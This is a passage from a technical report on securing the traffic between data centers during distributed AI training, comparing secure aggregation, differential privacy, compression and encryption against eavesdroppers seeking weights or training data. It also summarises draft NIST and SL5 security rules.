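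C·d*/((N − 1)B) + (d*/2) · log₂(N/(N − 1))

Here d* is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary, and C is a constant that depends on how the gradients are distributed. When there are many participants, both terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N. Over T rounds, the limit is T times as high. The proof assumes that all participants draw their data from the same source, and its assumptions exclude some common types of network.

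Elkordy and colleagues also estimated the leak in experiments with 2 to 50 participants and image classifiers of fewer than 90,000 weights. With more than 20 participants and batches of 32 images, the sum revealed less than 5% of the information in a participant's batch of CIFAR-10 photos, and less than 2% for handwritten digits. Larger batches reduced the percentage, but the total leak grew steadily with the number of rounds.

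The formula gives a much weaker guarantee for two training sites. With N = 2, the second term alone allows half a bit of leakage for each independent direction in which the gradients vary. A site's batch of 2 million tokens contains about 34 million bits of text, at 17 bits per token. If there are more than 68 million such directions, the limit exceeds the information in the whole batch, so the theorem doesn't rule out leaking all of it. The actual leak could still be far below the limit.

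A small percentage of a batch's information can also be enough to answer a specific question. Elkordy and colleagues estimate that a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 photos contains about 45,000 bits, and 5% of that is more than 2,200 bits. Whether a certain photo was in the batch is a single bit. In *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) found that secure aggregation gives weak protection against this kind of question, even in one round. They treated the other participants' updates as noise meant to hide one participant's update. Unrelated updates overlap so little in a space with very many dimensions that they hide each other poorly. They conclude that participants need to add real noise.

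Several rounds can reveal more if different participants take part each time. Suppose participants A, B and C each send a similar update from one round to the next, and the recorded sums are A + B = 9, A + C = 7 and B + C = 12. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 2A = 4, so A's update is about 2. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) presents a passive attack that separates selected features of the updates, which works better than separating the complete updates. In a large training run, the same sites normally take part in every round, so the eavesdropper would not have different sums to compare.

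For a company with two sites, masks would stop an eavesdropper from separating the sites' contributions, which is easy in an ordinary two-site all-reduce. The eavesdropper would get one total for 4 million tokens instead of two totals for 2 million each. Masking adds little practical protection here because both batch sizes are far above the rank limit of the most exact text attacks.

### Clipping and noise

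Differential privacy limits what the sum can reveal. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), a study of how institutions can analyze donors' immune cells together, notes that secure aggregation does not do this by itself. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, describe the usual training method:

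1. The computers calculate a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
2. They clip each one, scaling it down if its length exceeds a fixed limit.
3. They average the clipped gradients.
4. They add random noise to every entry of the average.
5. The optimizer applies the noisy average to the weights.

Suppose a batch has two examples, with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, −0.4), and the length limit is 1. The first gradient has length 5, so clipping shortens it to (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5 and stays the same. Their average is (0.45, 0.2). If the noise happens to be (0.1, −0.25), the optimizer receives (0.55, −0.05). Clipping limits the effect any one example can have, and the noise is large enough to blur an effect of that size.

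The formal guarantee compares training on a dataset D with training on D′, which differs from D by one example. For every set O of possible results,

Pr[result in O, trained on D] ≤ e^ε · Pr[result in O, trained on D′] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With ε = 2, including an example in the training data can make any result at most about 7.4 (e^ε) times as likely, apart from δ. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer trained on a certain text, they cannot justifiably raise that estimate above about 88%, even with unlimited computing power. If they start at 1%, the limit is about 7%.

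The weights remain exposed because the optimizer applies the noisy gradient. If the weights in the example start at (2, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1, plain gradient descent moves them to (1.945, 1.005). An eavesdropper who records the noisy gradient, (0.55, −0.05), and knows the starting weights can compute the same result. As with compression, the sites themselves have no more accurate copy of the weights.

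The guarantee covers intercepted traffic only if the sites add the noise before they exchange gradients. The usual analysis covers an observer who sees every noisy total from the run. If the sites add the noise after the exchange, an eavesdropper sees the gradients without noise, which the guarantee does not cover.

Two sites can instead each add noise with half the total variance. The noise in each site's message then has a standard deviation smaller than the total's by a factor of √2, so the privacy guarantee is weaker against an eavesdropper who can separate the messages. Secure aggregation hides the separate messages and reveals only the total, with its full noise. Elkordy and colleagues point to this combination as a way to reach a given level of privacy with less noise.

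In a pipeline, adding noise to the gradients does not protect the activations, which the sites send before calculating any gradients. An eavesdropper who knows the early layers could still recover the text from the activations.

### What differential privacy costs

In *VaultGemma* (2025), Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues at Google describe training a model with 1 billion weights using differential privacy from the start. At its release, it was the largest open-weight model trained this way. They used 2,048 of Google's TPU chips and ran 100,000 steps, each on an average of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 530 million tokens. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence, with δ at about one in 9 billion.

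| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. The comparison between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 partly reflects differences other than privacy, since VaultGemma used Gemma 2's training data and older recipe.

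The model also memorized less. Sinha and colleagues gave it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no matches, even when they allowed small differences. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorized some passages. An eavesdropper who copied such a model would therefore find it much harder to extract its training text.

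Repeated text has weaker protection because each copy counts as a separate sequence under the guarantee. Some documents appear up to seven times in VaultGemma's training data. For seven copies in seven sequences, the combined ε can be as high as 14, and e^14 is about 1.2 million, which is too large to be a meaningful limit. A password that appears in many different files has the same problem.

The huge batches are necessary because averaging over more examples reduces the noise. With a clipping limit of 1, the noise in each entry of VaultGemma's averaged gradient has a standard deviation of about 0.0000012. Across a billion entries, the noise has a total length of about 0.04, compared with at most 1 for the average of the clipped gradients. The noise's length grows with the square root of the number of weights, so for a trillion weights and the same batch it would be about 1.2, longer than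 the averaged gradient can be. Training can still work because random noise partly cancels over many steps, but privacy becomes harder to achieve as models grow.

McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights at different noise levels to measure how the noise affects training. They estimate that, with 10²² arithmetic operations, the best model has about 100 million weights under private training and about 10 billion under ordinary training. Beyond some point, more computation helps only if the developer also collects more data or accepts weaker privacy. They suggest that training a model with a billion weights efficiently could take data from a billion people, a loose privacy limit (ε of about 10) and 10²³ operations. These estimates extend well beyond the models they trained.

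### Tools for parties who distrust each other

Secure aggregation suits groups whose members want a joint model without showing each other their data. In the drug companies' project, each company is entitled to the finished model, but its compounds are trade secrets. A company could still test whether someone in the group had used a certain compound, but it could not tell which company had, as long as they all took part in every round. The participants added legal agreements to deal with the remaining risk.

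A company that owns all the training sites does not need to hide one site's update from another, and every site holds the complete model anyway. An outsider tapping the cable wants the sum of the updates, which secure aggregation is designed to deliver.

Masks also make updates harder to compress. SparseLoCo saves bandwidth by sending only 1.56% of the entries, but a masked update has a random-looking value in every position, even where the real value is zero. To keep the saving, the sites would first have to agree on which positions to send.

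Differential privacy can still be worthwhile for a single company because it protects people in the training data from anyone who later uses or steals the model. That benefit depends on how sensitive the data are and would be the same if the company trained at one site. Using differential privacy to protect a link between sites would add substantial overhead and still leave the weights exposed.

### Encryption between sites and between chips

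Encryption hides weights, updates, activations and token counts equally well, because it does not depend on what the numbers mean. It also leaves the model unchanged, since the receiving site decrypts exactly what the other site sent. The sites must keep their keys secret, but they can limit the damage if keys are stolen by agreeing on new temporary keys at short intervals and deleting the old ones. A thief who breaks in later would then find few keys that can decrypt traffic recorded earlier.

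Encryption protects traffic only between the devices that encrypt and decrypt it. If those devices are at the edge of each site, traffic inside the site may still be readable. An intruder there could copy it before encryption, but would often have easier ways to get the weights.

Some GPUs can narrow this gap with confidential computing, which keeps data readable only inside protected chips. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, measured how much this slows training when several NVIDIA H100 GPUs in one machine exchange gradients. With four GPUs, a training step took 8 times as long on average and about 42 times as long in the worst case. With eight GPUs, the worst case was about 82 times as long.

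The slowdown comes from repeated encryption and decryption. In each all-reduce across a ring of n GPUs, every GPU sends 2(n − 1) chunks and receives as many, which requires 4(n − 1) encryption and decryption operations. It also has to create or check a tag that reveals tampering, which is hard to parallelize. GPT2-XL needed 142 all-reduces per training step, so with four GPUs, each GPU performed 142 × 12 = 1,704 encryption and decryption operations per step. Without encryption, the exchanges took at most 2.6% of the backward pass time.

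Encrypting a link between sites would probably slow training much less than these figures suggest. Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption code because NVIDIA had not released its drivers for this setup, and they trained the GPT-2 models with one example per GPU, which left little computation to hide the delay. They also encrypted every exchange between neighboring chips, whereas hierarchical all-reduce sends only each site's total over the link between sites. In the earlier example of a trillion-weight model trained with DiLoCo, traffic on that link averages 2 gigabytes per second in each direction, a modest load for dedicated encryption hardware.

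Protecting the chips as well would be harder. Lee and colleagues did not test GPUs in different machines, but they expect further slowdowns in that setup because the processors between the GPUs may have to decrypt and re-encrypt the data.

### Draft rules for links between sites

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, lists training across several data centers as a separate threat. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept the traffic between sites, or secretly place themselves in its path and alter it. Their example of multi-site training is Microsoft's network of dedicated fiber-optic cables.

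The draft proposes more general solutions, including confidential computing and zero trust, which requires every user and device to keep proving its identity, even inside the network. It also mentions end-to-end encryption among ways to protect sensitive data, but sets no specific rule for links between training sites. Guo and Tomlinson describe the draft as groundwork for later guidelines and say that established standards for AI data centers do not yet exist.

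The SL5 draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is much stricter. It allows encrypted links between facilities for research and other work that does not need direct access to the most sensitive weights. Each link must pass through at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. But the standard prohibits direct network connections between the enclaves that hold the weights. Each enclave must also stay within a single facility, so training across distant facilities "may prove infeasible", as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge.

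The draft's limit on outgoing bandwidth is the main difficulty, because it assumes that the weights are much larger than anything the enclave needs to send out. Even compressed updates break this assumption over many rounds. With the Covenant-72B compression settings, an enclave training a trillion-weight model would need to send about 27 gigabytes per DiLoCo round, or 27 megabytes per second if a round lasts 1,000 seconds. At that rate, an intruder could send out all 2 terabytes of weights in about 21 hours.

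Carrying updates on encrypted drives avoids the network but allows far fewer exchanges. With one delivery per day, the 2,000 rounds in the earlier 23-day example would take five and a half years. Finishing in 23 days would allow only 23 exchanges, each after about 8,600 local steps. That is far more than the 1,000 steps in the longest DiLoCo test described above, so the effect on the model is uncertain.

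Thiergart and colleagues also want the chips themselves to encrypt everything they send and to keep the data inaccessible to their host computers. They report that current commercial chips fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, for example, memory protection depends partly on a separate processor, and commercial security guarantees exclude physical attacks.

### Protection against each kind of leak

The table also covers three measures from earlier sections: compression, rotated stage boundaries in pipelines, and secret starting weights. All entries except those on encryption and physical separation assume that the eavesdropper can read the traffic.

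| Protection | Weights | Training data | Size and timing of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Exposed if the total is readable | Hides single updates, but not what the total reveals | Visible |
| Differential privacy | Exposed | Limits what one example can reveal, if the sites add noise before sending; does not cover activations | Visible |
| Compression | Exposed | Unreliable protection | Smaller messages, visible rhythm |
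| Rotated stage boundaries | Hidden from most participants, but not from an eavesdropper who reads the rotations | Labels can still leak | Visible |
| Secret starting weights, never sent | Hidden in DiLoCo; may become largely exposed in long runs that send gradients | Harder to recover while the weights stay secret | Visible |
| Encrypted link | Hidden while keys and endpoints are secure | Hidden on the same condition | Visible |
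| Encryption from chip to chip | Hidden even from the host computers, if the chips and keys are secure | Hidden on the same condition | Visible |
| Encrypted link with constant-rate traffic | Hidden while keys and endpoints are secure | Hidden on the same condition | Only the constant rate is visible |
| No network link, encrypted drives | Hidden unless someone obtains the drives and keys | Hidden on the same condition | No traffic to record |
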